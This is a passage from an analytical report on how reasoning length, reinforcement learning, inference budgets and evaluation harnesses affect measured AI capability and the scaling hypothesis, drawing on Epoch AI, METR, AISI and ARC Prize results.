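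Newer models fit the pattern. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, which Ord estimates should help about as much as using three times as many tokens. On OpenAI's charts, o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on GPQA-Diamond and a test of software repairs. But Ord doesn't know how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, so the second comparison can't confirm his estimate. The first comparison isn't a clean test either, because Ho and Berg think OpenAI may have built o3 on a newer base model than o1's.

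Ord also estimates how much more reinforcement learning compute it would take to match a full GPT generation, which historically meant about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Using an exchange rate taken from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, he equates this with 1,000 times as much inference compute, and so about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. The result is very sensitive to that exchange rate. Jones's figure for Hex, 1.18 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each one of training compute, would reduce the estimate to about 50,000 times. Neither source measured the exchange rate for long chains of thought.

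Scaling up reinforcement learning was still an efficient use of compute at first, because it started from so little. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only about 9 per cent, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, and improves performance as much as tripling the tokens in every answer. This efficiency ends once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would then multiply total training compute by 5.5.

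Some developers had less room to increase reinforcement learning compute before it matched pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs, around 20 per cent of the compute used to pretrain its base model, so a fivefold increase would have made the two roughly equal.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts part of Ord's argument, that adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning on tasks a model can already solve with enough inference compute. But it describes the data behind the factor of 10,000 as thin, because OpenAI's original charts had no numbers on the compute axis and Ord read the slopes from a few points. Ord later found a version with relative numbers, which confirms the range of compute but adds no points.

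Better methods could also change the slope. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports experiments in which one training method improved more than twice as steeply as another on comparable benchmarks. If developers doubled the slope for o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning would match 100 times as much inference compute, and the disadvantage Ord found would disappear. But the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they show only that the slope can change.

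The same reply points out that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference compute. Ord's exchange rate can't express such gains, because the rate comes from problems where both kinds of compute were already raising the score.

### The cost of reaching the same score

Ord argues that longer reasoning creates a lasting expense because someone has to pay for the extra tokens in every answer. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any given level of capability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million tokens for the same score.

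That is 8.6 times fewer tokens, but each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. At the same rate, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year. If the higher price reflects more compute per token, compute fell by a smaller factor than the number of tokens did.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold each year. It attributes this to economic forces and more efficient hardware as well as better algorithms, so the price falls more than the number of FLOPs needed. It also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. Both can be true because a result can be expensive when a model first achieves it and become cheap soon after. If prices fell tenfold each year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

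Comparing costs at a fixed score leaves out tasks that older models could not do at any price. METR (2026), an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, cites a study by McFadyen and colleagues. The study found that the gains from one generation of models to the next came mainly from a wider range of tasks and greater reliability, not from using less compute for the same result.

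### More reasoning or larger tasks?

A model can use more tokens because it reasons longer about the same task or because it takes on a larger one. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in February 2026, proposes separating the two by measuring inference cost as a share of what it would cost to pay a person to do the same task.

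Suppose a person earns $100 an hour, and a model can do one-hour tasks for $3 each. A new model does eight-hour tasks for $24 each. It costs eight times as much per task, but $24 is still 3 per cent of what the person would be paid, so the extra spending only reflects the larger tasks. If the new model cost $400 for an eight-hour task, the share would rise to 50 per cent. Developers couldn't repeat that kind of gain many times before the model cost more than the person.

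To apply the test, researchers would plot the length of task each model can complete half the time against its cost as a share of human cost. The gain comes from what Redwood Research calls inference scaling if a new model can do longer tasks only at higher shares, but not if it can do them at the same share. The graphs in the post use invented data to show what its author expects, so they are not evidence of either pattern. The author suspects that progress in 2025 mostly came at a constant share, with exceptions such as the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

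A later post on the forum LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting …*, applied the test to METR's data. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. For each model, the post took successful attempts at tasks close to that length and divided the inference cost by the cost of having a human do the task. The median ratio was about 3 per cent for current leading models and had not risen as time horizons grew.

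The post also calculated how fast horizons would have grown if a company had capped its spending at a given share of human cost. With caps from 1/4 down to 1/32, horizons doubled about every three months, roughly as fast as without a cap.

Using only successful attempts favours cheap tasks, and including the failures raised the share of human cost for o1-preview, o1 and o3. The post also estimated costs from token counts and list prices, and METR had run the models with different supporting software. Even if the share in dollars is constant, compute may have grown. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has increased by 49 per cent a year, so the same share could pay for about 50 per cent more compute each year.

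Ord had earlier found moderate evidence that the cost of having AI do an hour's worth of human work was rising. He divided the most a model could spend on any one task by the model's time horizon. According to the LessWrong post, this divides the cost of unusually long tasks by the length of ordinary ones. GPT-5, for example, completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, but needed a limit above $10 per task to reach a horizon of that length. Ord's figures for o3 and GPT-5 also relied on o1's higher prices.

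The objection to his method is strong, but METR's data are not ideal for either analysis. In the discussion under Redwood Research's post, Ryan Greenblatt noted that METR's cost curves show how an agent performs when someone stops it early. An agent told its budget in advance might have done better for the same money.

The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet still holds, since it was given the same questions as its predecessor and used up to 30 times as many tokens. The evidence suggests that the move to reasoning models brought a large one-off increase in compute per task. Later models seem to have improved mostly without a further increase in compute relative to task size, at least in the software work that makes up much of METR's tests.

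### Effective compute

Better algorithms and training data also let developers reach the same score with less training compute. Researchers express this as effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) defines as

effective compute = compute-efficiency gain × training compute.

If a new method achieves the same result as an old one with a tenth of the compute, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs using the new method has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOPs relative to the old one.

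Ho and Berg used this approach to measure the value of reasoning. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then found where o1's score fell on it. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match o1. Across three benchmarks, the gain from reasoning was typically around tenfold, though individual estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times. But o1 also writes far more tokens than GPT-4o, so the calculation counts some inference compute as an improvement in training.

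Estimates of overall progress vary even more. In the studies that Epoch AI collected, the central estimates are that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to about 20 each year. Their error bars extend from around 1.1 to 300, and one method produced individual estimates as high as 400. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is a factor of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. Over two years, a factor of 2 would multiply effective compute by 4, and a factor of 50 would multiply it by 2,500.

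*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives one of the highest estimates of algorithmic progress. For each level of capability, it measures how quickly the least training compute used to reach that level has fallen. This minimum falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how the levels are averaged.

Commenters on the post objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks, to have seen the test questions and to have been trained to reason. The last objection matters most here because a model that writes more tokens can reach the same score with less training compute, and this method would count the whole reduction as progress in training.

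The gain from a new method can also depend on how much compute the developer uses. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations one at a time from small models to measure each one's contribution. Even after including other innovations from published research, they could explain less than a 100-fold improvement.

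Much of the remainder came from methods whose advantage grows with scale. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network, at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to 10²³ FLOPs, where the total efficiency gain exceeds 20,000-fold. That is 100,000 times the compute at which their experiments stopped. If the extrapolation is roughly right, a model's efficiency gain depends on how much compute it uses, and some of what looks like better algorithms comes from using more compute. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same research group, attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to methods that benefit from scale in this way.

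Better data may explain another large part. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that developers now choose and generate text to suit the skills they want models to have. He suggests that Meta's Llama 2 probably stores more information about obscure internet forum posts from 2008 than Alibaba's newer Qwen3, but nobody tests for that. Efficiency gains from such data apply only to skills that developers target and benchmarks measure.

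*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, questions whether training efficiency has grown exponentially. It argues that improvements for particular hardware or model sizes eventually reach a ceiling. Other changes, including reinforcement learning for reasoning, are important but can't easily be expressed as efficiency gains.

Effective compute is also partly circular. Researchers usually estimate the efficiency gain from benchmark scores, so they assign a higher effective compute to a model that scores unexpectedly well. The measure can describe past progress, but using it to predict a new model's score requires knowing the efficiency gain before testing the model.

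### How new small models match old large ones

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, according to Epoch AI, but scores much higher on MMLU. Even at low reasoning effort, it scores 80.4 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent for Chinchilla, which took almost twice as much compute to train as GPT-3. Ranking models from different years therefore requires accounting for changes in methods and data as well as training compute.

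Distillation makes raw training compute harder to interpret. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. But the teacher had to be trained first, so producing DistilBERT took at least 103 per cent of the teacher's compute in total.

Compute figures for a model's reasoning training can leave out the compute used to train other models it learned from. The reinforcement learning for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10²⁰ FLOPs, under 0.01 per cent of its pretraining compute. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, this stage took around 10²³ FLOPs, about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for the same stage of DeepSeek-R1, although the two models scored similarly on benchmarks. But Microsoft first trained its model on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia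 used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Neither company's figure includes the compute used to train o3-mini or DeepSeek-R1.

Overtraining has the opposite effect. An overtrained model half the size of Chinchilla could match Chinchilla's predicted loss with somewhat more training compute. It would rank above Chinchilla by training FLOPs but below it by size.

Epoch AI expects limits to how far small models can catch up. Below some size, a model probably cannot be a capable general agent, however its developer distils it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which would make progress at small sizes look faster than it is. Distillation can reproduce a capability with less compute, but it does not by itself produce a model more capable than the best available teacher.

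### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

Comparing two OpenAI models tests whether the one trained with more compute is more capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 nevertheless did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI used a smaller pretrained model and gave it more post-training. In an illustrative calculation, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, the developer can cut pretraining to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million without losing performance. This reduces the total from $202 million to $22 million, or about ninefold. OpenAI probably didn't apply the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because that would have taken more time, experiments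 and training data than it had.

If the estimates are right, GPT-5 is a clear counterexample to ranking models by training compute. Extra compute may still help, since GPT-5 might have been even better if OpenAI had trained a larger model in the same way. GPT-5 also had both better training and longer reasoning, so its performance doesn't show how much each contributed.

Other models fit the same pattern as this pair. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. Training compute for the largest models was growing about fivefold a year, or 56-fold over the same period, so many of the largest models were not the best ones.

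Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run. If the experiments used to develop each model are also counted, GPT-5 may have taken more compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

### What is known about the models of 2026?

Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute to train than GPT-4.5. The available facts about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, are consistent with this but don't settle it. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the model's training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 chips.

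The FLOPs depend on the chips' speed and running time as well as their number. If 100,000 chips could each do 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and ran at 30 per cent of that speed, they would do about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in 30 days and 7.0 × 10²⁶ in 120 days. The largest training run in Epoch AI's data as of July 2026, Grok 4, falls between these figures at about 5 × 10²⁶.

OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters GPT-6 Astra has either, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed capability scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 had the highest scores, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which runs to 3 December, lists no estimate of training compute for either. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can say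 whether the models with higher scores used more training compute.

Outsiders can't repeat Ord's decomposition for these models either, because it requires scores and token counts for the base model each developer started from. They can still vary the reasoning effort of a finished model. On Artificial Analysis's combined index, GPT-6 Astra scores 43 at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at high and 57 at maximum.

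## What does a score measure when reasoning time can vary?

GPT-6 Astra has four scores on the Artificial Analysis index, all from the same parameters but at different levels of reasoning effort. A score measures a model together with its reasoning budget, the tools it may use and the software around it, rather than the model alone. The software can affect the score more than the reasoning budget does, as it did when ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

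### One model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games. Players get no instructions and must find out by experiment how each game works and what its goal is. The score reflects how many actions a player needs compared with people who tried the same levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the game's state, passes on its moves and manages its memory.

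With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
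| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both use maximum effort and 45 when both use high effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

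The higher scores did not come from a bigger token budget. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter. Higher effort settings also usually lowered the cost, presumably because a model needs fewer moves once it has worked out how to play.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already described the likely cause. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the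 higher score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the "apples-to-apples" comparison across companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. The adapter figure shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both with labels. Mixing them is misleading, and TNW admits it did this when it compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8 per cent. That comparison made Astra's score about thirteen times Sol's, but with the same harness it was about eight times.

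Giving everyone the same interface can still disadvantage some models. Human testers remember what they were thinking two moves ago, but the Standard harness removes earlier reasoning from a model trained to build on it. ARC Prize holds that a future artificial general intelligence should manage with notes alone.

ARC Prize also tried a third harness, in which Astra could write and run code. Astra built maze solvers and planners, and ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. By that criterion, a model's memory of its own reasoning seems more like part of the model than a tool. I would use the Standard score to compare companies' models and the adapter score to judge what Astra can do in these games.

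### How much does the software usually matter?

In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) used DeepSeek V3.2 with its reasoning mode off throughout and changed only the software around it. Each of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks gives about three examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid.

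With the same parameters throughout, the model solved 15.5 per cent of tasks when it gave a single direct answer and 30 per cent when it used a structured chain of thought. A system in which five copies of the model looked for patterns, and another wrote a program and tested it on the examples, solved 57.5 per cent at $0.25 per task. The score rose to 67.25 per cent, at $0.62 per task, when the copy writing the program could request a new search for patterns after its program failed. The last two systems could submit two answers per task, and they called the model many times, so extra inference compute accounts for some of the gain.

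Software made no such difference when METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose agent software with Claude Code and Codex, the coding programs that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their models. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each program did better. Claude Code beat METR's software in 50.7 per cent of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, about what chance would produce, and Codex did so in only 14.5 per cent for GPT-5. Claude Code and Codex probably had no clear advantage because METR's software already let the models act, see the result and try again. Software seems to matter most when it determines whether a model can remember its work or check it.

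### Four ways to report a score

Suppose that a benchmark gives these accuracies for a model with 70 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The numbers are invented.

| Tokens per question | 70 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 65% |
| 100,000 | 85% | 65% |

The larger model scores higher in every row. But with the same compute, the smaller model can write ten times as many tokens, ignoring the compute used for attention. The comparison below gives both models equal compute.

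| Compute per question | 70 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs | 40% | 50% |
| 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs | 60% | 65% |
| 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs | 80% | 65% |

The smaller model scores higher at the first two budgets and lower at the third. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute between the rows, the larger model starts to score higher at about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs.

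An evaluator who tests only immediate answers would report scores of 40 and 20 per cent and miss what the smaller model gains by reasoning. Accuracy at a fixed budget is useful to someone who has that budget, but which model scores higher depends on the size of the budget and on whether it is set in tokens, FLOPs or dollars. If it is set in dollars, a change in prices could also change the ranking, even if neither model is retrained.

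The two models' best scores at any budget are 85 and 65 per cent. These scores show how well each model can do, but not that the larger one needs 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per question to reach its best. They also depend on the largest budget the evaluator was willing to test.

Only the whole curve contains all of this information, and comparing the curves of several models shows which training and inference budgets give equal scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* comes close to reporting whole curves. It joins a model's results at different reasoning levels with a line and labels the harness. Measuring a whole curve is expensive because an evaluator has to run the test at several budgets, including large ones.

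### What happens when evaluators raise the token limit?

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured such curves at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks and added data from two cybersecurity tests. The limits cover all the tokens a model reads and writes in one attempt at a task, and the gains are averages over the six models. TerminalBench contains command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro contains software engineering problems.

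| Benchmark | Usual limit | Raised limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because the usual limits were already high and the new limits were less than twice as large. But HealthBench scores barely changed even with a limit more than 600 times larger. The gpt-oss models had also improved little on HealthBench with more reasoning effort.

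The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, so the average gain is about one and a half problems per model. The gain varied widely between models.

The scoring was generous as well. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, which counted as a success if any of them was right. In half the runs, the model also received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Part of the gain therefore comes from a perfect checker, which a person with a new question would not have. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

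Larger budgets helped newer models more. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off at smaller budgets than their successors' scores did. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes the same pattern in cybersecurity, using a model's horizon, the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. For the best current models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The token limit also affects the measured rate of progress. On the trend over the past year, the best models' horizons doubled about 1.6 times as fast at the larger budget.

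AISI finds that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token limit affects long tasks most. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for its long-run trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit keeps results comparable over time, and that without it the best models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do, and reports the token budget as part of the result. For example, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

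Full curves of score against budget are affordable, at least for now. On its cyber tasks, AISI puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at around $10. But each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, and if that pattern holds, ten such gains require about a thousand times the budget.

### How do METR and Epoch AI handle the budget?

METR doesn't try to give every model the same budget. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it uses a small set of practice tasks to choose suitable agent software for each model. It then runs the model six times on each test task, up to a limit on tokens and time, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens.

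METR limited OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest limit it had used until then. It found only modest gains in the model's time horizon beyond 5 million tokens. In METR's test of Claude Code, raising the limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon.

METR's figure is therefore closer to the best score at any budget than to a score at a fixed one. AISI's finding that horizons depend strongly on the budget may still be consistent with this, because AISI's comparison starts at 2.5 million tokens, below the point where METR's curves flattened. METR's checks also used models from 2025, and newer models may keep improving at larger budgets. Newer models are harder to check because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

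METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max more tokens because the model's interface could not produce several candidate actions in one request, so the agent software used more tokens for each step. Equal token limits would therefore not have made the comparison equal.

Epoch AI leaves inference compute out of its Capabilities Index altogether. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that compares students who took different exams. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

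1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all three from benchmark scores alone, with no assumption about how capability depends on compute.

If a model has several scores on a benchmark from different reasoning settings, the index uses the highest, in order to capture the upper end of each model's capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The index can therefore combine one model's scores from very different reasoning budgets, and a model tested at more settings has more chances of a high score.

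In the formula, a higher score counts the same whether it comes from longer reasoning or better training. On ARC-AGI-1, with α = 0.21, raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent corresponds to about 13 points of capability, almost a year of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year. A gain on one benchmark would not move the whole index that far, but a reasoning setting that raised scores on many benchmarks could.

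*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that equal differences on the index need not represent equal gains in capability, because the spacing between scores comes from the statistical model. The essay compares the index to IQ, where the difference between 115 and 130 need not represent the same gain in intelligence as the difference between 85 and 100. Recording the budget perfectly would not solve this problem, though it would show what each score took to produce.

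### The price of a fixed score

*The Price of Progress* measures the budget in dollars. For tests between April 2024 and November 2025, it multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. It then estimates how fast the cost of a given score fell, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Annual fall in price for a given score | 90% confidence interval |
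|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The last interval includes 1, so the software data are compatible with no fall. The rate also depends on the score. On GPQA-Diamond, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest group of scores and 1.7 for the lowest. For open models, which face more competition on price, the researchers attribute a fall by a factor of about three a year to better algorithms, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this result half the weight in its estimate of how fast AI becomes more efficient, but notes that the result depends strongly on the score.

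The cost of running the best model available on each benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the extra inference needed to set new records outweighed falling prices.

The paper then compares progress with and without an adjustment for cost. At the unadjusted rate on GPQA-Diamond, a model scoring 50 per cent would be followed a year later by one scoring about 79 per cent. At constant cost, the later model would score about 66 per cent. The adjustment made much less difference on the other two benchmarks. It also made no difference on GPQA-Diamond when only the seven record-setting models were included, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of rising cost from that of time. The researchers ask evaluators to publish prices and resource use alongside scores, because without them nobody can tell whether a higher score reflects technical improvement or greater spending.

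### What is it for a model to be capable of something?

Whether the description of a capability should include a reasoning budget depends partly on what "capability" means. It could mean what a system does under stated conditions, what it would do if it tried, or what it could do with the best prompting and an ample budget.

Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky make a related distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge when memory, attention and time are short. A speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, when the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned under a tight token limit, it failed many simple mathematics problems that it could solve when it answered immediately. The distinction is less clear when a model fails without written steps. Its parameters may contain a sound method that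 it cannot carry out in one pass through its layers, so the written steps are part of how it applies that method.

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) defends a version of the second meaning. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Harding and Sharadin put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model is an agent. To test such a claim, an evaluator has to specify the questions, what counts as success, and the background conditions.

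Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and scores every possible next token. They treat the procedure for choosing tokens, the hidden instructions and the surrounding software as background conditions, but call this choice largely a convention. In their view, a feature can count as part of the model if evaluators hold it fixed in every test, and sufficiently complex software creates a new model.

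By this rule, evaluators can count long reasoning as part of a model that always reasons before it answers. For a model such as Qwen3, whose users can turn reasoning on and off, they have to state the reasoning budget as a test condition. The half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that outscored GPT-4o apparently did so with the help of a far larger verifier, so it looks more like a new system than a surprisingly capable small model.

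The three meanings of capability lead to different conclusions about the example at the start of this report, in which a small model solved a problem using 10,000 tokens while a larger model answered at once and failed. If capability means what a system does under stated conditions, the small model can solve the problem with 10,000 tokens, and the large one can't solve it with 100. Both statements are true, but they don't establish which model is more capable in general.

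If capability means what a system would do if it tried, the small model is capable of solving the problem, provided it succeeds reliably. The large model's failure is much weaker evidence about its capability, because trying to solve a hard problem normally includes taking time to think, and the large model had none.

Requiring reliability also excludes lucky attempts. Pythia-160M solved more than half of the MATH problems when given 10,000 attempts at each, but almost none on the first attempt. It would count as able to solve those problems only under the third meaning, with a perfect checker to pick out the right answers. That meaning is useless without a limit on the budget, because any model would eventually produce every answer.

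Time limits work better for people than token limits do for models. McFadyen and colleagues compare a tight token budget to testing an expert under severe time pressure. But an hour is roughly the same resource for every pupil, while a thousand tokens take far more compute on a large model than on a small one. A model can also split its budget among many simultaneous attempts, which a pupil can't do. And people who get extra time rarely get more than a few times the standard allowance, whereas the largest budget for Humanity's Last Exam was nearly 80 times the smallest.

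METR's comparison of humans and models mixes the two kinds of test. METR asks its human experts to finish as quickly as possible, while it gives the models enough tokens that more would hardly help. This is reasonable for measuring how difficult a task is, but a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model and a person did equally well under the same pressure.

The right budget depends on what the score is for. Harding and Sharadin stress that a test should resemble the conditions in which people will use the model, so a company choosing a customer-service system should test each one at a price and speed the company can accept. A government worried about cyberattacks needs results both at the largest budget a well-funded attacker could afford and at the small budgets available to an attacker with little money.

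## Does the scaling hypothesis survive, and what should forecasts track?

When a small reasoning model beats a large model that answers immediately, each conclusion about the scaling hypothesis needs a further premise, which is often missing. The result seems to count against two versions of the hypothesis, in which capability follows model size or training compute. It also seems to support the third, in which capability follows training and inference compute together.

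### Testing the three versions

The argument against model size runs as follows:

1. If capability follows size, a larger model beats a smaller one.
2. A small model that reasoned has beaten a larger one that did not.
3. Therefore capability does not follow size.

If the first premise means that size alone decides every comparison, the argument works, but that premise was already known to be false because Chinchilla, a smaller model, had beaten Gopher. The premise is more reasonable if it means that a larger model beats a smaller one when nothing else differs. The argument then fails, because the two models differ in reasoning as well as size. Refuting that version would require a smaller model to win with the same training text, methods and number of tokens per answer.

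Such results are rare. Boizard and colleagues tested five sizes on four kinds of task, with and without reasoning, and the score rose at all 32 steps up in size. The larger gpt-oss model outscored the smaller one in 43 of 45 comparisons. Kurtulush found that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 12 points higher than a 32-billion-parameter one on programming without written reasoning steps, but his scoring method may have caused this. None of these comparisons completely isolates the effect of size, since a larger model also takes more compute to train on the same text.

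A pair of models can refute the training-compute version of the scaling hypothesis only if we know that the better model took less compute to train. Outsiders can only estimate this for GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored below o1 on its own and slightly above it with search guided by a verifier. Its training compute is also small only if the total excludes the compute used for its teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

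Comparing a model with itself avoids this problem. On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-20b scored far higher at high reasoning effort than at low effort. Its training compute was the same in both tests, whatever the figure is, so training compute alone can't determine the score. It could still determine the best score a model can reach with any practical amount of reasoning. Legal limits on training compute depend on something like this weaker claim.

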